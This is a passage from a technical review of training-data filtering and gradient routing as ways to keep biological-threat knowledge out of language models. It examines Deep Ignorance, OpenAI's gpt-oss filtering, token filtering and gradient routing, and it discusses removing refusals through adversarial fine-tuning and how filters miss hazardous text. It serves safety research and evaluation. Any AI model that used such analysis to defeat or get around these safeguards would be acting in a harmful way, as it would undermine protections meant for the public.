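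But the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract in view, so the test measures whether a model can find a stated fact. A virologist is more likely to ask whether a result conflicts with earlier work, or why an experiment that succeeded in the paper fails in her own lab. Answering those questions takes background knowledge that the paper leaves out because its readers are expected to have it. The team suggests that combining what a model remembers with what it reads may give the best performance. If the filtered models fell slightly short even on easy questions, they would probably fall further short on hard ones.

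The team trained these models on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, so it could not have tested them properly on a full-length paper. The test also doesn't cover students who don't yet know which paper to look for.

The remedy also depends on which other safeguards a developer adds. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. It stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, and would presumably hinder a virologist just as much. It also reduces general ability. According to EleutherAI, adding it to the Strong Filter model lowered MMLU from 43.21% to 39.45% and HellaSwag from 55.90% to 48.03%, although a variant of the method did much less damage. Applied to the unfiltered baseline, the two versions lowered MMLU by 1.3 and 2.2 points, about as much as the Strong Filter did. By that standard,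 the loss from filtering is not large, but a developer who combines several safeguards may lose more general ability than the filtering results alone suggest.

### How much "unrelated" covers

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". This is fair for the Weak Filter but a little generous for the Strong Filter, since their appendix shows that the average general score fell, though only by half a point.

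PIQA and HellaSwag test knowledge unrelated to the filtered data, such as how to stack boxes or what usually happens next in a cookery video, so removing papers on hepatitis B should not lower their scores. The losses should appear in related knowledge, where the evidence is thin. The team split MMLU into biology and everything else, but published those results only as bars in a chart, without the numbers. The biology bar covers only high-school and college biology, because virology and medical genetics overlap too much with the threat test.

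That leaves about 450 questions. At a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives each model an error of about 2.3 points, so a real loss of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance. The questions also cover the part of biology least likely to suffer. Many web pages explain cell division and inheritance, so a model trained without half of the full-length research papers can still learn both. The team ran no separate test of immunology, laboratory methods or the treatment of infectious disease, where the removed documents would matter more. Clinical medicine is one of the 53 other MMLU subjects, so a loss there would barely change an average that also includes law and history.

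O'Brien and colleagues write that the small losses surprised them, given that the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the data. This moved them towards thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their results support that view for general ability and school biology, but not for specialist biology, because a model could lose a great deal of specialist knowledge without any of these scores changing much.

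The team acknowledges most of the study's limits. The models handle only text and had no post-training, and every test of threat knowledge was built from multiple-choice questions. The baseline was also weak for its size, scoring 53% on the full WMDP-Bio, against 67% for OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from another group. The team also avoided the difficult question of which biology is acceptable by taking an existing benchmark as its target.

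In the 2025 version, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks", though they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem. This is the limitation most relevant to working biologists, but they left it out when they shortened the list of limitations for the conference version.

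## OpenAI's gpt-oss, a released model trained on filtered data

The Deep Ignorance models were research models too weak to be of much use in a laboratory. In the same month, OpenAI released two far stronger open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and disclosed that it had filtered their training data. The larger one did well on biology tests, including tests of practical virology. These scores are weak evidence that filtering does little harm to a capable model's biology skills, because OpenAI published no unfiltered baseline and the scores would look much the same if the filter had removed almost nothing.

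### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI trained it on trillions of tokens of text, mostly about science, programming and general knowledge. The training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, more than a hundred times as many as one Deep Ignorance model took.

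OpenAI describes the filter in one sentence, writing that it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* adds little detail. It lists CBRN alongside child abuse material, hateful content and violence as things OpenAI screened out with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that flags unacceptable text. OpenAI also wrote there that filtering alone can't address harms that depend on context, and that most of its effective safety work comes after pretraining.

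OpenAI also took a second measure, reported only in the companion risk paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The company downsampled several biology datasets, so the model saw roughly half as much of them as it otherwise would have. Downsampling is cruder than filtering, which targets hazardous documents, because it removes a paper on plant genetics as readily as one on a dangerous pathogen from the same dataset.

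OpenAI left out nearly everything needed to judge the cost:

- what counted as CBRN material, and how the classifiers learned to recognise it
- the threshold, and the filter's precision and recall
- how much of the corpus the filter removed, and what replaced it
- which biology datasets OpenAI downsampled, and how large they were
- scores for an unfiltered baseline of either model

Neither document reports a performance loss from filtering. The closest thing to one is a comparison meant to show that the downsampling did no harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the filtered-out documents might score higher on their risk tests, but they did not train one.

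### Half the biology

To measure the effect of downsampling, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They first trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had done with gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. The two models scored about equally on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on biology tests. The team concluded that the downsampling "did not have a substantial effect".

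The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the CBRN filter, even though the heading of that paragraph refers to "filtering". OpenAI doesn't state whether o4-mini's training text went through the same filter. It probably did, since the filter dates from GPT-4o, and in that case any damage from the filter would affect both models.

The comparison is a loose test even of downsampling. The team published the biology scores as a chart, and the two models differ in more than their biology data, including how well they recall facts. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions answered without a browser, OpenAI reports 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini. The company attributes the gap to gpt-oss's smaller size, which is plausible. A modest loss of biological facts would therefore be hard to distinguish from a general shortage of facts.

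A small effect would still make sense. Suppose that downsampling keeps each document with a probability of one half. A fact that appears in k of the documents then vanishes from those datasets with this probability:

P(fact lost) = (1/2)ᵏ

The chance of losing a fact is then 50% if it appears in one paper, 12.5% if it appears in three, and about 0.1% if it appears in ten. Standard laboratory methods appear in thousands of papers, so a model would keep them and lose mainly findings that appear in only one or two. Few benchmarks include questions about such findings. OpenAI may instead have kept every document and trained the model on each one half as often. No fact would then disappear, but the model might learn the rarer ones poorly.

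### The biology scores

Three of OpenAI's tests measure practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI used 108 questions from ProtocolQA, in which the model has to explain in a short answer how to fix an error that someone has added to a published protocol. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own practice and that are not online. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple-choice and covers what people usually learn from colleagues or by trying it themselves.

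OpenAI published most of the scores only as bar charts. The figures below come from Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial summary that seems to be machine-generated. These rounded percentages are approximate. For example, on the tacit-knowledge test, the summary lists a fine-tuned gpt-oss about a point below o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues report that it scored a point above.

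| Model | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 | 23 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with browser, no refusals | 26 | 25 | 75 |
| o3, with browser, no refusals | 39 | 32 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 24 | 18 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 18 | 75 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 22 | 17 | 68 |

The last three rows are Chinese open-weight models tested without a browser, so the fair comparison is with the first row. Gpt-oss matches or outscores all three on the two protocol tests, and only Kimi K2 clearly outscores it on tacit knowledge.

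The gap with o3 is much larger, at 13 points on ProtocolQA when both models have a browser. This gap can't be used as a measure of the filter's effect, because o3 is a stronger model in general, and o4-mini, which was trained on the full biology data, did about as well as gpt-oss. Some of the gap could still come from the filter, and nothing OpenAI published rules that out. The tests are also so short that they could easily miss a loss of a few points. At these scores, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about four points on ProtocolQA and six on TroubleshootingBench.

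OpenAI tested virology with questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It reports that every model it tested on an earlier set of 350 troubleshooting questions beat the average human score of 40%, and that o3 scored highest. Wallace and colleagues then used the 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), along with three other SecureBio tests. Averaged over all four, their fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, o3 scores twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of the VCT. If gpt-oss scores close to o3 on virology in particular, it has kept most of its practical knowledge of virology.

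METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's risk-testing methods and recommended further checks on ProtocolQA. It reported in October 2025 that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI had fixed the problems and rerun all the models. METR doesn't describe the problems. OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites, so one problem may have been that models with a browser could look up the original protocols.

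Because of the correction, only scores from the same version are comparable. Comparing gpt-oss's new score with an older, inflated one for o3 would show a gap that looked like damage from filtering. The review does not assess the filter itself. OpenAI had limited the review to ways of bringing out or measuring dangerous capabilities, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

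OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially to estimate what a capable attacker could get from it. It judged that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the "High" capability level in its safety policy.

### The health scores

HealthBench grades a model's replies in realistic health conversations. All scores here come from OpenAI, which ran the gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning setting.

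| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |

Gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o3 and beats o4-mini by 7.5 points. On a third version, limited to criteria that several physicians had agreed on, it scores 90.0, slightly below o4-mini's 91.8.

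These results make it unlikely that filtering did serious damage to everyday medical knowledge, but they are weak evidence about anything narrower. Most health questions people ask a chatbot don't require knowing how to grow a virus. The benchmark also measures clear explanation and good judgement about when to see a doctor, which a model learns largely in post-training. GPT-4o, whose filters OpenAI reused, scores 25.6 points below gpt-oss-120b. Post-training and reasoning probably account for most of that difference, which is far larger than any plausible effect of a CBRN filter.

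### Three explanations for the virology scores

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, commented soon after the release that gpt-oss did not seem substantially worse at any biology task. Greenblatt had hoped that a CBRN filter would remove enough virology text to greatly lower VCT scores, but saw no sign that it had. Greenblatt thought it most likely that the filter did very little, but gave about a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

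A comparison with general ability supports this reading. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ranked gpt-oss-120b behind DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on its overall index (quoted in Willison, 2025), but gpt-oss beat both on OpenAI's protocol tests. If filtering had removed much of the model's biology knowledge, it should have done worse in biology than its general rank suggested, but it did slightly better. The comparison is rough, because the index emphasizes different skills and OpenAI chose the biology tests.

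The filter may instead have removed only overtly hazardous documents. SecureBio designed the VCT to cover virology methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material, so VCT scores would not drop under such a filter. The loss would appear on questions closer to what the filter removed.

There is a faint sign of such a loss. The released gpt-oss refuses to answer OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats. According to Paper Notes, a version trained not to refuse scored about 63% without a browser, while Kimi K2 scored 67%, DeepSeek R1 74% and Qwen3 77%. A precise filter would produce this pattern, with a deficit on the threat questions and none on protocols. But Wallace and colleagues treat differences of about five points on this test as noise, and the three rival models differ from gpt-oss in every part of their training. The scores are a reason to take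 the precise-filter explanation seriously, but they don't establish it.

The filter may also have missed much of the text it was meant to remove, as Greenblatt guesses. A tool built to flag hateful or violent text could easily let through a methods paper on culturing viruses, because the paper contains no hostile language. OpenAI's CBRN classifiers may do better, but the company has published no test of them.

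These two explanations are hard to tell apart because a filter that targets very few documents and a filter that misses most of a large set can remove the same amount of text and leave the model with the same score on a virology exam.

The remaining possibility is that filtering did lower the model's ability in virology and later training restored it. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss on a wide range of problems, including science, and taught it to reason at length. The model's GPQA score rises from 67.1% at the lowest reasoning setting to 80.1% at the highest. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* also found that extended reasoning usually improved biology scores. A model that did not learn why a cell culture fails may be able to work it out from general biology.

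However, it can't work out an arbitrary fact that way. Even training on the removed subject did not easily restore the knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, so general science problems probably wouldn't restore much after a strict filter. Later training probably hid part of any loss, but it seems the least likely of the three explanations to be sufficient on its own.

### What would tell them apart

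OpenAI could settle most of this with measurements on its own data and models. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Measurement | Precise filter | Low-recall filter | Ability restored later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on documents that experts have labelled | High | Low | High |
| Harmless virology papers removed | Few | Few or many | Many |
| Gap to an unfiltered baseline, straight after pretraining | On threat questions only | Little or none | On threat questions and virology |
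| The same gap after post-training | On threat questions only | Little or none | Much smaller |

The first two rows need no new model. OpenAI could run the old filter over a few thousand labelled papers and publish the results without revealing how the filter works. This would distinguish a low-recall filter from the other two explanations. Counting the virology papers removed would also give a first idea of how much the filter harms legitimate biology.

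The other rows need an unfiltered baseline, and two tests that Wallace and colleagues already used would suit that comparison well. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few pathogens of high concern. A precise filter should lower the pathogen score and leave the molecular biology score unchanged. The gpt-oss scores alone can't show whether the filter did this, because one test may be harder than the other.

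Money was probably not the obstacle to a second, unfiltered training run. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than the larger model, or a little over 210,000. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, training it again would have cost about $530,000, close to the value of the computing contract that paid for all the Deep Ignorance pretraining. A second run of the larger model would have cost about $5 million.

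### What the release can establish

Without an unfiltered model as a baseline, OpenAI's scores don't show how much filtering lowered performance. gpt-oss-120b scored roughly 23% on TroubleshootingBench, which is compatible with no loss or a loss of several points.

The release does show that filtering of this kind need not leave a model useless to biologists. OpenAI applied a CBRN filter, halved part of its biology data and still produced a model that was among the best open-weight models of its time on practical biology. A virologist choosing between gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 in August 2025 had no visible reason to avoid gpt-oss.

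The gpt-oss result is much less useful to a developer who wants a filter that works. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered threat scores on the hardest version of the test to the level of guessing, with only small losses elsewhere. OpenAI has not shown a comparable effect for gpt-oss. A stricter filter could cause larger losses, and the gpt-oss scores give no way to estimate how much larger.

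## Removing words instead of whole documents

The filters in the Anthropic and Deep Ignorance experiments removed whole documents. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published tests of token filtering, which removes single words or pieces of words and leaves the rest of the document. When both methods removed the same amount of unwanted knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering. However, the unwanted knowledge in these tests was medicine, which limits what the results can show about virology.

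### Medicine as the forget domain

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they chose a subject that small models do learn. They tried to remove medical knowledge (the "forget domain") while keeping knowledge of biology, a nearby domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text.

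The researchers drew the boundary mostly from the topics that medical exams cover. "Medicine" includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, neurology and medical genetics, but also virology, immunology and pathology. "Biology" covers most of the rest, including animal behaviour and the non-medical parts of genetics and biochemistry. Because virology and immunology are both marked for removal, a filtered model that knew no virology would count as a success in this experiment. A filter for biological threats should try to keep general knowledge of both fields.

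### How the words get their labels

A token classifier learns from text in which every token is already labelled, and nobody had such text for medicine. Rathi and Radford derived the labels from the internal activity of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits that activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme.

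1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. The team dropped features whose descriptions fitted badly and kept 600.
2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above the average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated at least one of the features at all. The program repeated this step until no more tokens joined, so that the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".
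4. Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team trained a much smaller classifier on about 8 million tokens labelled in this way.

The small classifier combines two 224-million-parameter models, one that reads the text forwards and one that reads it backwards. It needs both directions because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and the context that shows which may come later in the sentence. The classifier's F1 score on web pages was 0.89, measured against the Gemma labels, which are noisy.

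This classifier has to process every token, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist to spare most documents closer review. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. By that rule, scoring the corpus takes about 8% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

### Hiding a word or only not learning from it

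During pretraining, a model's loss on a document adds up its errors on all the tokens. Token filtering gives each token a weight m:

loss = − Σ mᵢ × log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

In ordinary training, every token has a weight of 1 in the loss. Rathi and Radford set the weight to 0 for medical tokens, so the model isn't trained to produce them. They tried two versions. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text, so the model can still use them to predict what follows. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the original token never reaches the model.

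An article on hospital architecture might contain the sentence "Nurses insert the catheter in a room facing the garden." Masking "insert the catheter" keeps the whole sentence in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict that phrase. The model still learns that "in a room" can follow it. Removal replaces the phrase in the input with a run of blanks.

A model can learn much about a masked word from the words after it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used masking for this purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts, with the toxic parts masked. The model became better at recognising toxic comments without becoming more inclined to write them. In a second experiment, models learned facts about invented entities from documents without being trained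 to predict the entities' names, and could answer questions about them.

That is useful for content moderation, but a biological filter is supposed to keep the model from understanding the subject. Rathi and Radford's results also support removal over masking. Their largest model needed about four times as much additional medical text to catch up with the baseline after removal as after masking. The drawback of removal is that the model has to learn biology from sentences with missing words.

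### Less biology lost for the same medicine

One sample passage in the paper describes a water-saving hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page, but a token filter can blank out the remark about food poisoning and keep the part about water.

Many documents contain only a little medical text. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 40% were up to one-tenth medical, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. A document filter can remove the medical text in the 40% only by deleting a lot of other text, so in practice it leaves most of that medical text in. It also deletes too much non-medical text in the documents it flags. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical according to the Gemma labels.

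Document filtering probably wastes less than Rathi and Radford conclude. They say that half of what it removes is removed by mistake, but many of the unlabelled tokens in a medical article must be words like "the" and "however", or ordinary phrases that connect medical statements, and biologists lose nothing when those are removed.

Comparing trained models is fairer. The team trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which either token filtering or document filtering had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post manuscripts. At any given medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering.

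For the same reduction in a model's medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserves more of its knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford show this comparison only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Both methods still remove some knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford also report that more aggressive token filters made their models worse in every area.

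The test texts may also have favoured token filtering. The team removed medical documents from the biology test set, then removed unrelated tokens with the same Gemma-based method that had supplied the token classifier's labels. The biology score therefore leaves out much of the text that mixes biology and medicine, and mostly covers the kind of token the classifier had learned to keep.

### What 7,000 times less compute means

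A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into compute. They plotted the unfiltered baseline's loss at several model sizes against the compute used to train each one, and read off where the baseline had the same loss as a given filtered model. The result is a compute ratio:

compute ratio = baseline's compute at equal loss / filtered model's compute

The largest model trained with token removal predicted the text of medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

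The team trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. A compute ratio of 1/30 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion, and a ratio of 1/7,000 to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so the 1/7,000 figure probably relies on extending the baseline's curve below that size, which makes "thousands" safer than "7,000".

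The ratios became more extreme as the models grew. The filtered models improved at medicine with size, but more slowly than the baseline did.

Compute ratios also make differences in loss look larger, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If ten times more compute lowered the loss by 10%, a ratio of 1/7,000 would mean a loss about 50% above the baseline's, and 1/30 would mean one about 17% above. On the same assumption, a 1% rise in loss on harmless biology would be equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the training compute.

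A ratio for biology would therefore be the natural figure to compare with the 7,000. Rathi and Radford's appendix shows curves for biology and general text only as charts, and they state no ratio for either.

### Another team's figures for biology

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report some of the missing numbers in *DETER*. They were testing a different method, which trains a model against medical text during pretraining, and reran both kinds of filtering for comparison. They used the same corpus and nearly the same definition of medicine, in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

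The document filter removed 20% of the corpus. The token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered baseline. The biology questions are MMLU's high-school and college biology sets.

| Parameters (millions) | Document: medicine | Document: biology | Document: general | Token: medicine | Token: biology | Token: general |
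|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 224 | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| 521 | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1,030 | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.72 means that the model typically gives each token of the right biology answer about half the probability that the baseline gives it. In medicine, an increase of 2.61 means about a fourteenth of the baseline's probability. The drop is much smaller in biology than in medicine, but it is not slight, and it shows no sign of shrinking as the models grow.

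Token filtering did roughly twice as much damage to both medicine and biology as document filtering. The biology loss was 24% to 35% of the medical loss under document filtering and 25% to 33% under token filtering. By this measure, token filtering was stronger at these settings but no more selective.

This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's result, because they compared the methods at equal medical loss. To match the token filter's medical loss, Glarou and Jaggi's document filter would have had to remove more documents, and the extra ones would have contained less medicine and more biology. But a developer who switches to token filtering and keeps removing a similar share of the text should expect the model to know less biology.

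Token filtering also made the models slightly worse at predicting general text, by 0.02 to 0.06, while document filtering made them slightly better. This is probably because deleting a document frees space for another, while a blanked token still takes up space in the training text. A model trained with 15% of its tokens blanked therefore learns from 15% fewer tokens.

Document filtering did badly on another of Glarou and Jaggi's measures. In the smallest models, it raised the loss on bioRxiv abstracts about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical papers. They had set the filter to catch 99% of medical documents, and its precision was only 45%, so it presumably removed a lot of biology too.

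### Exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models further to answer questions. On multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered the score on MMLU's biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects. Rathi and Radford report "no noticeable degradation" on any of the retained subjects in the main text, but they mention the drop in biology in a chart caption.

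Glarou and Jaggi found a much clearer biology loss on the same MMLU subjects, probably in part because they showed the models no answer options, and visible options can hide part of a loss. Some of the loss may also be intended, since school biology includes human physiology, which is on the list for removal.

In the free-response test, the models answered common health questions from HealthSearchQA, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers by a factor of 10 according to the main text, and by up to 20 according to a caption. Relevance and coherence fell by a factor of three or four. Document filtering had a milder effect.

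The printed examples include answers to the question of how to tell a cold from Covid. The baseline model's answer describes a sore throat and a runny nose. The document-filtered model's answer is that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. With token removal, the model's answer is that both are a lack of heat. None of these answers includes an admission of ignorance, so a legitimate user who strays into the filtered subject may get a fluent but false answer instead of no answer.

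The control was a set of about 3,000 everyday instructions with the medical ones removed. Filtering degraded performance on it very slightly in a single run. There was no free-response test of biology, the domain the filter should have spared, even though that format had revealed the most damage in medicine.

Refusals are a partial remedy for false answers, and token filtering produced better-targeted refusals than document filtering. The team trained each model to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered models refused new health questions twice as often as the baseline and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would be a serious nuisance for legitimate users.

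### From medicine to virology

Threat-related virology is harder to separate from ordinary virology than medicine is from biology. Medicine and biology have separate exams and largely separate journals, and a word like "catheter" clearly belongs to medicine. Threat-related and ordinary virology share a vocabulary and many methods. Context can show whether "virus" refers to an infection or to software, but the same sentence about how a virus enters a cell may be equally useful to a vaccine developer and an attacker. Sometimes the hazard comes from combining statements that are harmless individually, so there is no particular word to remove.

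A finer boundary means more labelling errors, and token filtering is sensitive to them. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and training larger models, but a lower threshold in a threat filter would probably remove more ordinary virology. They write that filtering is "hard to get right" for dual-use information.

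Filtering biological threat data may be easier than filtering medicine was, for two reasons. First, medicine made up a large part of the corpus, with 18% of documents flagged, while O'Brien and colleagues' most selective filter removed less than 1%. Biology as a whole would therefore probably lose less to a threat filter than it did here. Second, developers could manage without a sparse autoencoder with features for threats, because token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents worked only slightly worse. Biosecurity experts have already labelled thousands of papers as whole documents.

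There is some direct evidence that single words matter in this field too. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, scored the tokens in a mix of threat-related and general text by how much they helped a model on WMDP-Bio. Filtering by these scores raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. The model's knowledge of ordinary virology may depend on the same words, but only a separate test of that knowledge could show whether it does.

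A filtered model may also be hard to control within the forget domain. Rathi and Radford found that their small filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as the baseline, but were worse at distinguishing infectious disease from neurology. If this carries over, a model that has lost most of its virology could learn to refuse virology questions in general, but would have difficulty refusing only the dangerous ones. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio used virology as the forget domain when they tested a way to confine knowledge to removable parameters, but they treated the whole field as dual-use, so their test doesn't settle where to draw the line within it.

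## Training the knowledge into parts that can be removed

A developer who filters data decides before training what the model won't learn, and every user gets the same filtered model. Gradient routing postpones part of that decision. The developer trains on the whole corpus but steers most of what the model learns about the dangerous domain into a reserved part of the network, then switches that part off. This could do less harm to legitimate biology than filtering because the method tolerates some labelling mistakes and because the developer can leave the reserved part on for vetted users. So far, the evidence is better for the benefit to vetted users than for the tolerance of labelling mistakes.

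### Steering what each weight learns

For each stretch of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight that would reduce the prediction error. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a factor m:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m × gradient

In ordinary training, m is always 1. Here it depends on the subject of the text and the weight's location in the network. For a virology paper, m is 1 for the reserved weights and, at least some of the time, 0 for all the others. (Token filtering also blocks learning from chosen text, but it does so throughout the model.) The whole network still helps to predict the paper, so the reserved weights can use the model's general knowledge of English and need to store only what is specific to virology. On some of the other text, the developer switches the reserved part off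 during training so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "cell". Deleting the reserved part at first raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on threat-related biology papers (by 1.69). After brief further training, the increase was 0.18 on the papers, six times the 0.03 on general text. But the team did not test the model on harmless biology, where words like "DNA" and "cell" are just as common.

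### When a label is missing or wrong

If a filter misses a hazardous paper, the paper trains the whole model like any other text. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing can limit how much a missed paper trains the weights outside the reserved part, through an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled virology papers makes the reserved weights good at predicting virology. When an unlabelled virology paper comes along, those weights are already active and already predict much of it, so the rest of the network has little error to learn from.

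In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a variant of this method called selective gradient masking. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. So about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter would have let all of it through. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

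Absorption doesn't directly help when a classifier wrongly flags harmless papers, which is the kind of mistake that hurts legitimate biology. If the classifier flags an immunology paper, filtering deletes it, while routing trains the reserved weights on it, and most of what the model learned from it is lost when the developer deletes those weights. Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both missed and wrongly flagged data and found that routing left the model worse at English than filtering did at nearly every setting, though the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

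Any reduction in harmless documents lost would have to come from keeping the threshold high. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, lowering the threshold caught seven more hazardous documents but raised the number of harmless documents lost from 4 to 49. If the reserved weights absorb most of the hazardous knowledge that the filter misses at the high threshold, the developer can keep that threshold and avoid the extra losses. This is a good argument, but nobody has tested it at the boundary between threat-related and ordinary virology.

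Absorption could also take in legitimate biology, because it works by resemblance and ordinary virology resembles threat-related virology. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single reserved slot in a language model. The words most closely tied to that slot afterwards included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. A reserved part meant for a few dangerous pathogens might similarly absorb a lot of knowledge about harmless ones, which the public version of the model would then lose.

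### Biology removed from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues' second experiment suggests this is a real problem. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article one topic, and the articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the text. For selective gradient masking, the team reserved 1.5% to 3% of the components in each layer.

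The team compared this with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology. The team trained all the models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

Shilov and colleagues published the raw losses only as charts, but they converted them into compute by fitting a curve to unfiltered models of four sizes. On a curve of that kind, the compute ratio is:

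compute ratio = (baseline's loss / tested model's loss)^(1/β)

The exponent β describes how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It is about 0.046 if ten times more compute lowers the loss by 10%, as assumed earlier. If the baseline loss is 2.50 and the tested model's loss is 2.55, the ratio is (2.50 / 2.55)^(1/0.046), or about 0.65. The tested model's loss is only 2% higher, but an unfiltered model could have reached it with 65% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues call the other 35% a compute penalty.

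The table gives their penalties as ratios, so 1 means no change. The adjacent fields are the three that only the strict filter removed, and the general topics are culture, geography, and history and society.

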